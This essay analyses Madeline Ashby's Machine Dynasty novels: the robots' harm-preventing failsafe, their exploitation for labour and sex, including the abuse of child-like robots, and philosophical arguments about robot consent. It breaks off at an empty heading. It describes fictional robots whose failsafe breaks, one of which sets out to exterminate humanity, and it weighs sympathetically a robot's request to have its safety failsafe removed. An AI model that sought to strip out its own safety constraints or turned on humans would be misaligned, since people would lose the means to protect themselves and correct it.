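# Madeline Ashby on abuse, consent and servitude between humans and robots

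## What are Ashby's robots, and what does the failsafe do to them?

Madeline Ashby, born in California in 1983, is a science fiction writer and consulting futurist who lives in Toronto. Her Machine Dynasty trilogy, *vN* (2012), *iD* (2013) and *ReV* (2020), is about humanlike robots whose makers designed them to love people and to break down if they ever hurt one. According to *Madeline Ashby*, a 2020 profile in Locus magazine, her first master's degree focused on Japanese animation, cyborg theory and fan cultures, and her second was in strategic foresight. Her clients as a futurist include Intel Labs and the Institute for the Future. Much of this work consists of "science fiction prototypes", short stories about technologies still in development. In *Full Bio*, Ashby describes the job as helping clients see several possible futures and judge how ready they are for each, and she does not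 claim to predict anything.

Ashby's robots grew out of her work on the first degree. She told Odo (2012), in *Interview with Madeline Ashby*, that while writing her thesis she was watching anime series in which one character has many bodies. She began to wonder what would distinguish a copy from its original, and decided it was memories and experiences. Her robots are von Neumann machines, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, which can build complete replicas of themselves. Her characters shorten the name to vN. In SciFi Fan Letter's *Author Interview* (2012), she called such a machine "a fantastic metaphor for reproduction", because people also learn and create largely by copying.

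### The story in outline

Amy Peterson is five when *vN* opens. She lives in California with Jack, her human father, and Charlotte, her vN mother. Her grandmother Portia, a vN who can kill humans, arrives at Amy's kindergarten graduation, kills a boy and attacks Charlotte. Amy eats Portia and grows an adult's body within moments. Portia's mind survives as a partition in Amy's memory, where she argues with Amy and sometimes takes over her limbs. Amy goes on the run and meets Javier, a vN whose clade (a line of vN with the same body model and the same intended job) worked in rainforests. Javier is the main character of the second book, *iD*. By the third, *Rev*, according to Salon Futura's review, Portia has left Amy's body and spread through the internet. She wants to exterminate humanity, while Amy wants a peaceful way out.

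Each book focuses on a different robot. *vN* mostly follows Amy, and *iD* follows Javier. Before *ReV* appeared, an interviewer for the website PSTD put it to Ashby that the plan was for that book to follow Portia. The first two novels each begin with a prologue from a human's point of view, and these prologues contain most of what the reader learns about where the vN came from.

### Who built them, and how they live

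New Eden Ministries, a global megachurch, funded the technology behind Ashby's robots. In the prologue to *vN*, which StoryBundle's *The Complete Machine Dynasty* reprints, Jack recalls that the church expected the Rapture at any minute. (Some evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Christ will take believers up to heaven and leave everyone else to a period of disaster on earth.) New Eden wanted to provide companions for the people left behind, so it collected donations, bought real estate, and spent the proceeds on programmable matter, language processing and software for reading emotions.

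The Rapture did not come. Young people from the church sued its pastor, Jonah LeMarque, and many of his council for sexually exploiting them, and the church put the robots on the market by selling licenses to its vN patents to pay the settlement. LeMarque kept back only the failsafe. He argued that this way nobody could ever use vN to hurt people, and the judge who sentenced him remarked on the irony.

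A vN has a titanium and graphene skeleton, aerogel muscles and silicone skin. It feels no physical pain. It eats metal. Restaurants and groceries sell vN food made from ingredients such as iron and aluminium ore, while vN who cannot afford it swallow discarded electronics and pick the indigestible plastic out through their skin. Food also drives growth and reproduction. *The Education of Junior Number 12* (Ashby, 2011), a story that Ashby's publisher put online before her first novel, follows Javier, who is three years old, as he trains his twelfth son. The boy is the size of a toddler at two days old. After half a box of vN groceries he is three inches taller, and before long a human girl thinks he could be in middle school. A grown vN who keeps eating iterates, meaning it becomes pregnant with a copy of itself. Javier calls this a faulty self-repair cycle, "like cancer".

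The same biology lets Jack and Charlotte slow Amy's growth by rationing her meals. She grows at a human child's pace and has time for a childhood, which most vN never get, but she is always hungry. When a young vN starves, its digestive fluid builds up and gets into its saliva, and Amy's spit burns a hole in the school floor. Her principal tells Jack that his daughter is going hungry and hints that she may report him, because some men keep child-like vN small to abuse them. Jack acts out of love, but he uses the same method as those men, and nobody could tell his motive by looking at Amy.

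### How the failsafe works

A machine that must never hurt a human has to recognize who is human. For this, New Eden used affect detection, software that infers emotions from a person's face and behavior. In the prologue to *iD*, reprinted in StoryBundle's *iD*, an engineer named Derek tells the church's archbishops that this is a mistake. He argues that people themselves are unreliable at reading emotions from faces. He adds that engineers can get a decision out of the software only by reducing feelings to crude either-or choices, such as pain or pleasure and laughter or crying, but the archbishops want to move on.

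Derek, a man who shows little emotion, shares his house with a prototype called Susie. She has been reporting on whether he is real or something the church made to test her. He doesn't get angry when she expects him to, and he seems too calm when he ought to be frightened. She concludes that he is an android and stabs him with a screwdriver. She recognizes him as human only when he bleeds, weeps and curses her, and then her failsafe goes off. She stutters, repeats the same two words faster and faster, and collapses.

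The failsafe did not stop Susie because it protects whomever a vN takes for human, and she had taken Derek for a machine. The failsafe can also treat a robot as human. In the second chapter of *iD*, Amy tells Javier that he loves her, a fellow robot, only because she acts human enough to fool his failsafe. This is one reason she doubts that he can consent to anything with her.

An ordinary vN that recognizes a human also feels affection. Javier says that he loves all humans equally because his programming makes loving them a priority, and when a little girl asks whether he likes humans best, he reflects that she talks as though he could switch that love off. Amy disagrees. In Ashby's *vN (Excerpt)* (2012), a chapter set in a restaurant, she tells her human boss that the failsafe is different from love and "just makes us sick", and she notes privately that she felt nothing for her prison guard.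 But Amy's own failsafe does not work, so Javier is a better guide to how an ordinary vN feels. Amy seems to know that she is a poor witness by *iD*, where she admits to Javier that without the failsafe she cannot see what is so great about humans.

Marina Berlin, who reviewed *vN* for Strange Horizons, observed that Javier's failsafe inclines him to obey humans as well as to avoid harming them, and complained that Ashby never explains how one leads to the other. The roboticist Robin Murphy (2018) offers an explanation in her review of the novel. She reads the failsafe as covering psychological harm, so disappointing a human counts as harming one, and a vN feels intense pressure to keep people happy. This goes further than anything Javier tells his son, but it fits his observation that the failsafe makes him notice every hesitation in a human's voice or face.

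A playground scene in the 2011 story shows most clearly what happens when a vN sees someone hurt. Three older girls corner a younger one and snatch her reading device. Javier covers his son's eyes and shuts his own, but he can still hear her crying, and he starts to feel sick. The boy begins to stutter. Javier knows that if this goes on, his memory will start to corrupt itself, which will eventually kill them both. He jumps down from his tree and makes the girls stop. Later he tells his son that it is a kind of allergy to human suffering, which gets worse the longer a vN waits to respond.

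A vN can end the sickness by stepping in or by looking away, and vN often look away. In the prologue to *vN*, a teenager at a lakeside beach cuts his hand on a cheap knife. Charlotte stares at the sand between her toes, a homeless vN hides his head in his arms, and the vN behind the snack counter close their eyes. Charlotte offers to help, since her clade was built for nursing, but Jack fears that the sight would short her out, so he reminds her that her healthcare software is switched off and goes himself. The boy tells Jack he wishes vN could help with this kind of thing. New Eden had wanted robots that would rush to the injured, but the vN at the beach avoid looking at the boy. Elsewhere the design works as intended. Amy says that vN of Charlotte's model guide migrants across the desert because they have to help even when helping is illegal.

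Images of violence against humans can also trigger the failsafe. Javier says a vN can usually tell fiction from fact, but nobody relies on that, so broadcasters mark dangerous programs with a small clockwork eye that appears just before the violence. In Jack's house, the display then delays the signal and searches for another program. Cartoon violence doesn't trigger the failsafe, because the programmers had no human reactions to work from when they coded that part of the system. Violence against vN doesn't trigger it either, so a vN can watch another vN being beaten with no ill effect.

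In *iD*, a recording of Amy's attack on Portia circulates with a failsafe warning, which seems odd given that last exemption, since the attack is one robot eating another. Javier's youngest son, Xavier, admits to having watched it but says he stopped when the warning came up. The warning is probably there because of a five-year-old boy named Nate. Before Amy reached the stage, Portia had seized him by the ankle and thrown him into the crowd, and he died in front of everyone. A recording that began a few seconds early would show his death, which could destroy the mind of any vN who kept watching. In the hall, Jack tried to shield Amy's eyes from the body for this reason. She slipped out of his arms and ran straight at Portia without a stutter, which in hindsight was the first sign that something in her was different.

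A vN that itself harms a human suffers the same breakdown as Susie. This is why Javier lies still when a woman slaps him, though he could easily overpower her, and wonders what it would be like to defend himself. In *iD* he describes the great care he takes with human bodies as self-preservation. He holds back because he knows that hurting someone would wreck his mind, and because he feels an affection he cannot turn off, but nothing physically stops him from striking.

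### How it broke

In *vN*, a guard who comes to collect Amy from the restaurant says the authorities do not know what caused the failsafe to break and will hold her whole model for research until they do. Ashby explains in *iD* that a group of hackers with a sexual interest in breaking the failsafe did so in some vN designed for nursing. Portia led the ones who escaped. She then bred for the fault, repeatedly copying herself and killing the copies, until only Charlotte matched what she wanted. Charlotte found out about the killings and fled, and later iterated Amy.

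Reviewers give a different account. Murphy says that humans deliberately weakened the failsafe in a batch of nurse robots after a disaster, so that the robots could perform amputations and other painful procedures, and that Portia later exploited the weakness. Salon Futura likewise describes special programming that let nurses give injections, which Portia learned to subvert. The passage in *iD* attributes the break to hackers, and it should settle who broke the failsafe. Still, a nurse that collapsed at the sight of blood would be useless, and Charlotte's disabled healthcare software suggests that her clade once had some kind of exemption. That would explain why the hackers succeeded with nurses in particular.

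Because a vN reproduces by copying itself, a fault in one can pass to all its descendants, and suspicion falls on every vN with the same face. After Amy is exposed, the authorities round up her model, and Nicoll, in *Runaway Robot*, rightly describes a nationwide hunt for the whole clade. Berlin found it implausible that the human world does not panic or round robots up, but that describes only its response to vN in general. Most of Amy's clade surrender, and the guard says that they march into his truck by themselves. Amy's boss takes her willingness to go as proof that her failsafe works. In fact it doesn't work, and Amy has her own reasons for going, including that her mother is locked up where she would be taken.

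### Asimov's Laws and the robots' side of the story

Raets (2012), in *The Electric Things Have Their Life Too*, calls the failsafe a variation on the Three Laws around which Isaac Asimov built his robot stories from the 1940s on. Under the First Law, a robot must not harm a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must also obey human orders unless that would break the First Law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the other two. In content, the failsafe is close to the First Law, including the part about doing nothing.

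The failsafe works differently from Asimov's laws, though. Asimov's robots follow ranked rules, and his plots depend on conflicts between them. A vN has no such ranking and instead gets sick when it sees a human suffer. No Second Law makes Javier follow orders, which he does mostly out of affection. Self-preservation, the subject of the Third Law, becomes the way the failsafe is enforced, because a vN that lets a human suffer in front of it puts its own mind at risk.

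Ashby told PSTD that she thought a lot about "the total absurdity of the Three Laws" while writing. She described Asimov's stories as programming problems, or "riddles", and said she never connected with them emotionally. Asimov might have accepted part of this. Murphy points out that he designed the Laws to sound reasonable and to go wrong in endless ways, so that he would never run out of plots. But while a contradiction in the Laws is a problem for a clever engineer to solve, Ashby's robots have to live with the flaw in their failsafe, and readers see it from the robot's point of view.

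She came to that viewpoint through revision. The prologue to *vN* began as a short story about a man who discovers that his wife and daughter are machines. Ashby then decided that this was a *Twilight Zone* plot and that the interesting story was the one the robots would have among themselves. In *Madeline Ashby, "ReV"*, she told the podcast host Rob Wolf that there are plenty of stories about humans who cannot tell robots from people, but very few in which robots judge what a human being is. None of her robots wants to become human. In *My Favorite Bit*, Ashby says that they already consider themselves complete people, and that the humans in the books are "obstacles to be overcome and not ideals to be reached".

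Raets saw a drawback in this choice. He found Amy so easy to take for an ordinary girl that a mention of defragmenting her memory came as a jolt, and he thought Ashby could have made her stranger. A second difficulty is that Amy, the heroine of the first novel, is one of the few vN without a working failsafe, so for most of that book the reader sees its effects from outside, much as Jack does. The reader sees them from inside through Javier. In *iD*, when Amy hauls a submarine up from the seabed, he begins to stutter just from imagining what the change in pressure might do to a crew.

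## How do people exploit robots that cannot refuse?

Javier cannot turn people down, though a robot that must not let people suffer could in principle do so. In the opening of *iD*, Ashby writes that the people who slept with him "knew he couldn't say no" and knew that the failsafe was the reason. Boing Boing (2012) wrote that the failsafe turns vN into "pathetic servants, sex-slaves, and whipping-posts". Berlin complained that *vN* never explains how a rule about protecting people came to have this effect, and other reviewers have explained it in different ways.

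### From protecting people to pleasing them

Murphy assumes that vN escaped the strict form of Asimov's Second Law when they became conscious. They can disobey an order, but the failsafe, which Murphy thinks treats a human's distress as harm, still puts them under intense pressure to obey. Murphy asks how having to obey differs from having a hardcoded urge to obey.

Her reading explains why a vN gives in, but not the case that Berlin, in Strange Horizons, found most chilling. A woman who had become Javier's lover sold one of his children to a pedophile. Javier could not stop her, and by Berlin's account his programming also made him feel that whatever she did was right, so he went on loving her. A robot that only dreaded upsetting people could have given in to her and still loathed her, so Javier's failsafe must shape what he feels about people as well as what he can bear to see. io9's *The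 Most Messed Up Book About Robot Consciousness Ever*, an early review of *vN*, describes a similar shift in how the reader understands the failsafe, which at first seems to shut robots down at the sight of an injury and later seems to force them to love humans however badly humans treat them.

The designers also seem to have wanted obedience for its own sake. In the prologue to *iD*, which StoryBundle reprints, Pastor LeMarque makes the archbishops laugh by joking that New Eden can improve on Eve, because the prototype Susie at least knows how to follow an order. Derek, the engineer who lives with her, reflects that her hardcoded programming makes her do whatever people ask without hesitation. The models that companies later sold may not have kept all of her obedience. Still, her design narrows Berlin's gap, since nobody at New Eden ever planned a robot that would protect people and otherwise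 do as it liked.

Yet vN do disobey. The book blog Smorgasbook (2016) noticed that the robots in the first novel seem comfortable ignoring most orders, which makes forced sex a bigger problem for them than forced labor. Javier steals, escapes from custody and copies himself illegally. Affect detection may explain the difference, because the failsafe responds to what a vN sees and hears. A vN can see that a lover looks hurt, but it has no face to read when it breaks a law or ignores an absent employer. If that is right, the pressure is worst when a vN is alone with one person, and Javier's best defense is to leave, which he does repeatedly. Berlin describes him as constantly seeking out humans and having to fight his own nature to stay away from them.

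People can also use the failsafe to force robots into acts other than sex. In *iD*, according to Nicoll, humans who want Amy dead decide to use Javier's failsafe to make him kill her.

### Jobs, wages and scavenging

Once New Eden had licensed its patents, industry put vN to many kinds of work. Library Journal, reviewing *ReV*, describes companies mass-producing "a new servant class". Reactor's *Cracking the Failsafe* (2013) lists babysitters, bodyguards, nurses, gardeners and security guards among the vN of the second book, along with sex therapists and "slaves of all sorts". The same review mistakenly claims that Javier's makers built him for sex, but *iD* gives rainforest work as his clade's purpose. Javier tells his grandson that his own father worked there on a big crew with his brothers, and that a jungle cat once took off the father's hand, which grew back. Employers lose very little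 by sending workers who heal like this into danger.

In *vN*, Amy hides in a more ordinary workplace, a restaurant in the Electric Sheep chain. The chain is robot-themed, and its waiting staff are mostly vN. A compulsory daycare takes up a third of the restaurant's basement and keeps vN employees from running away to iterate. It also trains their replacements, small vN who play old cooking games and take tests for food handler permits. Mack, the assistant manager, is about six months old and came straight out of the chain's training program. Amy suspects he has never really been anywhere else.

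Amy earns wages and tips, so she is not formally a slave. Her boss, Shari, lends her a storage pod in the parking lot to sleep in and later argues with the guard who comes to take her away. Shari prefers vN to people because they are consistent and come with "No betrayal. No issues." Amy cleans bathrooms and hauls kegs, but her main job is to smile. Customers photograph her all evening and touch her without asking. Amy decides that it isn't a bad life, and that the luckiest vN go home afterwards to people who love them.

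Javier spent years without a home of that kind. Strangers groped him while he slept under bridges, and he searched dumpsters for electronic waste to eat. He fed the plastic he couldn't digest to a recycling machine, which paid him in coins. Some of the people he had sex with also paid him. They claimed to understand how hard his life was, but he thinks they understood nothing. Berlin points out that young-looking, attractive female vN often attach themselves to a human provider out of the same desperation. Amy discovers that most people assume her mother married Jack for a stable life.

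On the island that Amy controls in *iD*, vN have other ways to earn. Javier, who finds it strange to have a job, grows mangos, avocados and Sichuan peppercorns, none of which he can eat, and sells them to people who live on ships and floating settlements. The islanders test robot animals for outside companies. Javier's twin sons, Matteo and Ricci, have sold the story of their family life to a media agency that shows it in five countries, where its fans are mostly human women. The twins no longer have to sleep with anyone for money, but they still live by charming humans, as their father always encouraged them to.

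*ReV* opens with a much worse job at Hammerburg, which Salon Futura describes as a horror theme park where guests can sleep with vN who play vampires and werewolves, stake the vampires, or burn village women as witches. The vN die, and the park needs rapid iteration to replace them. Because violence against vN does not set off the failsafe, the surviving cast can watch the killings and keep working.

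### Two fathers

Jack kept Amy hungry so that she could have a childhood. At the Electric Sheep she meets a man calling himself Q.B., who does the same to his vN because he is a pedophile. He has two small vN with him, Yui and Rei, who look about ten and seven, though Rei is only turning two. Q.B. asks Yui to see that her sister doesn't eat her birthday cake too fast. Amy is pleased to learn that other parents grow their vN slowly, because it makes her own parents' decision seem less weird. Q.B. then tells her about his pedophilia, saying that vN are his only outlet and that without them he might hurt "real children".

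Berlin calls Q.B. a convicted pedophile who acquired his "daughters" knowing that abusing a vN would not count as a crime. In the scene, Q.B. mentions no conviction, only that his past was part of why he lost a job tending damaged vN at the camp in Redmond. The law is also less clear than Berlin suggests, since the principal hints at reporting Jack, which implies that somebody would have taken the report. Whatever the law is, Q.B. doesn't fear it. He is a regular at the restaurant, and he tells Amy what he is within minutes of meeting her, with both girls at the table.

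Q.B. argues that he spares human children by turning to vN. This defense works only if Yui and Rei are not real children, which Ashby makes hard to believe. When his eyes fill with tears, both girls comfort him, and Rei squeezes his hand and tells him that he doesn't need his old job any more because he has them. A human child may also feel loyal to an abuser, but she might stop feeling that way or tell someone. Q.B. has chosen victims whose makers designed them to love him, and he can hold back their growth as long as he controls their food.

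Neither Jack nor Q.B. lets a child decide how long to stay small. On the island in *iD*, Javier lets his son Xavier decide. Xavier is roughly a year old and could be an adult by now, but he has chosen to keep looking nine or ten. Javier's only condition is that Xavier must live by kid rules while he stays a kid.

Amy has also set aside part of the island as an orphanage and covered it in flammable fog. If a human trespassed there, she could raise the temperature and set the fog alight. The intruder would burn, but the children would feel nothing and grow new skin. When Javier asks her about this, she avoids his eye, then answers that humans have no business there.

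### "The Education of Junior Number 12"

Javier's twelfth son had no such protection. In the blog post *Story*, Ashby announced the tale of his training and called it "pretty dark and depressing". She wrote the first version in 2009 and 2010 for another publisher, who held it for almost a year and then rejected it.

The education in the title is largely about learning to handle people. Javier has lived with humans in several countries, and in his experience these relationships start with a meal. Humans enjoy feeding vN, like the cartoon robots on the food wrappers, and ask whether he can taste anything. This time an American woman gives him food to thank him, and he thinks that some time in a human household would teach Junior the subtler points of living with humans.

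The ending confused at least one reader, who asked in the comments what happened to the boy. Ashby replied that a woman named Brigid gave him to a man in a supermarket parking lot, and added, "The man was probably a pedophile." She said she calls the child Diego.

This is presumably the same loss that Berlin describes from the novel, although in Berlin's account the woman sells the child and in Ashby's she gives him away. The failsafe doesn't protect him in either version, because it reacts to human suffering and no human suffered. Javier's lessons didn't help him either. A vN without money needs to know how to win a human's favor, but Junior also needed to recognize dangerous humans and refuse to go with them, and his design made that difficult. Javier is not a careful parent, either. He usually leaves his sons once they can fend for themselves, and he abandoned the next one, Xavier, in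 a junkyard.

### Girls, dolls and heroines

Ashby has said that she was writing about human girls as well as robots. She told PSTD that the first thing a girl loses as she grows up is "the sense that your body is your own". The girl learns that other people feel free to comment on it, touch it and judge it. Ashby said that a good metaphor for this is Amy's discovery that the world sees her as "just a doll to be played with".

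The metaphor fits Amy better than most vN, because her failsafe doesn't work and she could refuse. When a teenage customer at the restaurant takes her chin and tells her she is pretty, she pulls away at once. Portia warns her that she is out of character, since an ordinary vN would crave the attention "Every time. With everyone." Amy is in hiding and needs two weeks' pay to reach her mother, so she makes herself smile and wave at him. Many human waitresses have smiled at customers for similar reasons. The metaphor is harder to apply to Javier, because girls, unlike him, are not programmed to love the people who mistreat them.

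Ashby wanted to put a man, Javier, in a role usually given to women. She told the blog terribleminds in 2013 that he is in "traditional heroine territory" because he can't fight back against people who want to exploit him. He has to scheme, seduce and beg, like the women in the novels of Thomas Hardy and William Thackeray, and people feel that they can buy him off the shelf. Ashby said that the dominant culture gives men little room to be vulnerable, and that she wanted to reverse the situation after writing about an almost invulnerable woman. She also wanted him to be an "homme fatale" who uses his sexuality as a weapon, so he is not only a victim. But he uses that weapon by pleasing people, which his design already pushes him to do.

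Her novel *Company Town* (2016) shows people selling sex on very different terms. It is set in New Arcadia, a city of towers floating around a dead oil rig off Newfoundland. The main character, Go Jung-hwa, works as a bodyguard for the United Sex Workers of Canada, Local 314. Union members can turn clients away, and Hwa deals with those who won't leave. Javier sold sex for a time with no union, no bodyguard and no ability to hit back. Hwa's protection has limits, and her friends begin to die during the book.

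### Does this world make sense?

Berlin did not find the society in Ashby's *vN* believable. She wrote that people have invented strong, intelligent robots guaranteed never to harm them, yet apparently have no use for them. Most vN are homeless and jobless. Pedophiles seem to be almost the only people who have found them any employment, which she called "exaggerated and unbelievable". She added that humans are somehow xenophobic enough to shun robots but not enough to get rid of them.

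Murphy's review, *Asimov's Laws lead to Pedophilia*, in effect argues the opposite. She reasons that any predator can use a robot that can refuse only when somebody faces immediate physical harm. Abuse follows from the design, so Ashby doesn't need to invent an unusually wicked society to explain it. Asimov's stories went no further than committed relationships with adult-looking robots, and Murphy credits Ashby with following the logic to its end. She also thinks the real world is "already there", and refers readers to a podcast conversation with the robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe. Her argument explains well why abusers would want vN, but it leaves Berlin's other question open, because hospitals and building firms ought to want them too, and could pay more.

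*iD*, published after Berlin's review, shows that some employers do. Besides the farming and television work, vN security forces help keep the peace when governments change. A trader who visits the island lost his parents, both American diplomats, in a revolution in a country that refused to let vN in. Even in the first novel, a restaurant chain relies on vN staff, so "almost the only" is too strong.

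The most likely explanation for the vN's poverty is that they copy themselves. A new one can do an adult's job within months, and the Electric Sheep raises its next workers in the basement. An employer who can replace workers this easily has no reason to pay much or to keep anyone who causes trouble. This explanation could also answer Berlin's point about xenophobia, since people may despise a group of workers and still want their cheap labor. But by *ReV*, with failsafes failing and Portia loose on the internet, governments start looking for a way to dispose of the vN.

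Nicoll also objected that such advanced technology should have more uses than humanlike robots. *iD* contains one grim example. The submarine that attacks the island has a hull of printed muscle under a layer of modified vN skin, which Amy recognizes as coming from Javier's clade. By then people use vN skin like leather. This only partly answers the objection, because cheap materials that repair themselves ought to have transformed building and medicine as well.

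Berlin's point about proportion is stronger. She observed that most of the female vN Amy meets who have a human partner are suffering abuse of some kind, and the wider range of jobs in *iD* doesn't change what a reader of the first novel sees. Smorgasbook's reviewer had nearly the opposite complaint about the same book. The reviewer found the forced sex disturbing and asked whether Ashby had given the subject enough space, since the novel does little to examine it apart from Javier's decision to leave humans for Amy.

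## Can a robot built to love humans consent?

Ashby told Wolf in 2020 that the failsafe "became a way to talk about free will and consent". The argument that her novels imply runs roughly like this:

1. Sex is permissible only if everyone involved consents to it.
2. A person consents only if they could have refused.
3. The failsafe either punishes a vN for refusing a human or takes away its wish to refuse.
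4. So when a vN says yes to a human, its yes gives no permission.

*Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, a philosophy paper, notes that ethicists usually treat valid consent as a condition of permissible sex, and that children and unconscious people lack the mental capacities to give it. An adult vN has those capacities. Javier understands what people want from him, but he is not free to refuse. The blogger at Tsana's Reads (2013) asked whether sex with vN might not really be rape because they feel no pain. But a patient under anaesthetic feels no pain either, and assaulting one is still unacceptable.

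The second step is easier to attack. John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with somebody he has been longing to see, and gladly stays without trying the door. He stays willingly, though he could not have left. A vN might likewise say yes willingly, though it could not have said no. But if the man's companion knows the door is locked, she can't infer from his staying that he wants to be there, because he would be there either way. The people who slept with Javier knew he could not refuse, so they couldn't infer from his yes that he was willing.

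Matthew Lloyd, who reviewed *iD* on Goodreads in 2018, read the book as showing that nobody can determine consent where there is an imbalance of power. This claim is weaker than the fourth step and easier to defend. Some vN may be willing, but a human cannot tell which, and so should not rely on a yes. In *vN*, for example, Jack's wife Charlotte could probably have refused him, because Portia bred her for a broken failsafe, but Jack took her for an ordinary vN and had no reason to think she could refuse.

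### Punished refusal and installed desire

A vN that hurts a human gets sick and may lose its mind. If it says yes to avoid this, it is in much the same position as someone who says yes at gunpoint. New Eden's engineers, not the lover, created this threat years earlier, but a lover who knows about it still takes advantage of it.

Consent is harder to judge when a vN wants to say yes. Lloyd wrote that the failsafe "makes them want it" and also leaves them unable to choose. Tsana's Reads described a less direct effect, in which vN want humans to be happy and so feel compelled to be good lovers, even when sex might not otherwise interest them. *Re-Read* (2021), a blog review, noted that Javier's makers built him to enjoy his own abuse to some extent, and suggested that this allowed Ashby to distinguish consent from enthusiastic consent, which requires eagerness as well as agreement.

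The stricter standard is no safer for a vN, because a designer can build in eagerness. Ashby writes that Javier's pleasure depends entirely on the signs of pleasure he detects in the other person. Even a considerate partner who checked whether he was enjoying himself would mostly see their own enjoyment reflected back.

One objection is that nobody chooses their own desires. Humans get theirs from evolution and upbringing, so if an installed desire cancels consent, perhaps no human has ever consented to anything. Arcadio, a character in *iD*, comes close to saying this in a passage that Lloyd quotes, where he says of humans that "They're machines, too" and just run different programs.

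The two cases differ in whether the desire can change. A person in love may notice that their partner treats them badly and fall out of love, or stay in love and leave anyway. Javier's affection covers all humans and survives whatever they do, as it did when a lover sold one of his children. So the argument applies to installed desire only where nothing the vN learns could alter it. A robot built to like people but able to lose that liking would be in a much more human position.

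Ashby makes a slightly different distinction. She told PSTD in early 2016 that none of us can choose whom we love, but that we can choose how to deal with it, and that Javier lacks this second choice. On her account, the problem is this missing choice rather than the love itself, since plenty of people manage to keep away from someone they love when they should.

### Amy and Javier

Early in *iD*, Amy and Javier live together on her island and share a bed, but she won't have sex with him. A Dr Sarton has told her that Javier wants her only because he grew up among humans and she is just human enough to fool his failsafe. Amy says it wouldn't be right because "you can't choose".

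Javier has no answer and privately admits she is technically correct. He remembers watching on a monitor at the Redmond camp while scientists tried to break her. He begged them to stop and almost failsafed, then tore the skin off his hands crawling through ducts to reach her. He now thinks he did it to make himself feel better. This memory supports Sarton's theory, since an ordinary vN can watch another vN suffer and come to no harm, but Javier's failsafe reacted as it would have to a human victim.

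So he asks Amy to rebuild him without the failsafe. She once rebuilt herself using the combined processing power of the vN that make up the island, and he wants her to do the same for him. He says he would then choose her all over again, "free and clear". She tells him it isn't that easy, and refuses.

Amy's scruples about consent don't extend to everything. When the submarine attacks and one of the boarders is about to shoot Javier, she sends an electromagnetic pulse through the island that knocks out everyone on the beach, including Javier and his sons. He wakes up angry and points out that she won't have sex with him for fear of exploiting his programming, yet she will knock him out without asking. Amy can fairly answer that it was an emergency. She has a worse excuse for what she did a little earlier, when he began to stutter at the thought that raising the submarine might kill its crew.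 She kissed him, which shut down both him and the failsafe, and went on raising it.

On the beach Javier asks again, and she says that she can't. Later, inside the submarine, she explains that if she remade him she would see everything he has ever done and everyone he has done it with, which is too much for her for now. Javier puts it down to jealousy. Kara.Reviews' *Review of iD* describes her as citing consent issues when she refuses to hack him, but consent is her reason for turning down sex. She leaves the failsafe in place because she doesn't want to look at his past. That is a very human reason, but it fits badly with her principle, since she thinks his lack of choice is serious enough to rule out sex and still won't face his memories to fix it.

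The couple give too little attention to Amy's own consent. A year earlier she was in kindergarten. Javier suspects that she doesn't want sex at all, yet he keeps raising it. Lex, a Goodreads reviewer, found this disturbing, even allowing that Javier is only about four and that human norms may not apply to robots. Amy would be entitled to refuse him even if he had never had a failsafe.

### Asking to be changed

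If Amy had refused the hack on grounds of consent, she could have pointed to a real puzzle. She believes that the failsafe makes Javier's yes to sex worthless. He asks her to remove it while he is still under its influence, just after she has turned him down, and he thinks of the request as bringing out "the big guns". If she agrees, she rewrites his mind at his request even though, by her own account, he can't choose. If she declines, he stays unable to choose, and every later request will have the same defect.

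The puzzle is less severe than it looks, because the failsafe pushes Javier towards pleasing and protecting humans and so casts most doubt on what he says when he is being agreeable. Removing it would please no human and would put some of them in danger. His request also upsets Amy, and he repeats it after seeing how much. An employee who tells a demanding boss that he wants to quit probably means it, even if the boss should wonder whether he means it when he says he would love to work the weekend.

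It also seems perverse to withhold the power to choose out of respect for choice. Doctors treat an unconscious patient without asking, partly so that the patient can make decisions again, but that patient wakes up loving the same people, and Javier might not. He feels an exasperated tenderness for humans, whom he compares to old, chipped, handmade pottery, and Amy feels nothing of the kind. He might come out of the island glad of the change, though his earlier self might have been appalled by who he had become. He would also be able to kill, which gives humans a stake in the decision. These are good reasons to go carefully and to tell him plainly what he could lose, but they hardly justify never explaining, which is what he complains about.

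Other writers have tried out what Javier proposes. Emmet Asher-Perrin's *All Robot Love Stories Are Conversations About Consent* (Reactor, 2018) describes two novels in which a robot is freed and then has to decide whether to be with a human who loves it. In Annalee Newitz's *Autonomous*, a man buys the autonomy of his partner, a military robot called Paladin, and asks her to come to Mars. She encrypts her memories, has her first private thoughts, and goes with him. In Cassandra Rose Clarke's *The Mad Scientist's Daughter*, a robot called Finn takes a job on the moon once he is free, to get away from the woman he loves, and they get together only later. Javier is sure that he would choose to be with Amy, as Paladin chooses her partner. He may be right, but Amy can't know that until he is able to leave her, as Finn leaves the woman he loves.

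### Wanting what one wants

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" offers a way to describe Javier's situation. Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined two drug addicts with equally irresistible cravings, one who hates his craving and wants a different desire to move him, and another who is delighted with his. In Frankfurt's view, a person has free will when they are free to have the will they want. Neither addict has this freedom, because the craving would win whatever he thought of it. But Frankfurt held that the contented addict still takes the drug of his own free will, because he has made the desire that moves him his own.

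Javier resembles the unwilling addict when he begs Amy to hack him, but not entirely, because he likes being fond of people. He seems to want to love them but to object to that love controlling what he does. Ashby told PSTD something similar.

A vN that was perfectly happy with its failsafe would resemble Frankfurt's contented addict. By Frankfurt's standard, it could sleep with a human of its own free will. By the novels' argument, its agreement would still not count as permission, because it could not refuse. These views could both be correct. Frankfurt was mainly interested in when a person is responsible for an act, and someone can be responsible for going along with something without having given anyone else the right to ask for it. In a footnote, he also considered a contented addict whom somebody else had deliberately made that way. He wrote that both people might then be fully responsible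 for the addict's taking the drug, though neither would be solely responsible. By the same reasoning, a vN that embraced its failsafe would not absolve New Eden of responsibility.

Ashby told PSTD that her robots have always been self-aware in the technical sense, but that in *iD* Javier gains "true self-awareness", stops running on autopilot and starts making "meaningful decisions for himself". In Adventures in SciFi Publishing's *Book Review* (2013), Gregory Pellechi agreed that Javier ends the book more self-aware, but noted that his apparent decisions often turn out to be reactions that other characters have already anticipated. A Goodreads reviewer called Laura had the opposite complaint, that Javier finds a way around everything and always seems in control. Pellechi's point is more damaging to Ashby's claim, because a man can understand exactly why he keeps going back to people who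 mistreat him and still go back.

### The poisoning

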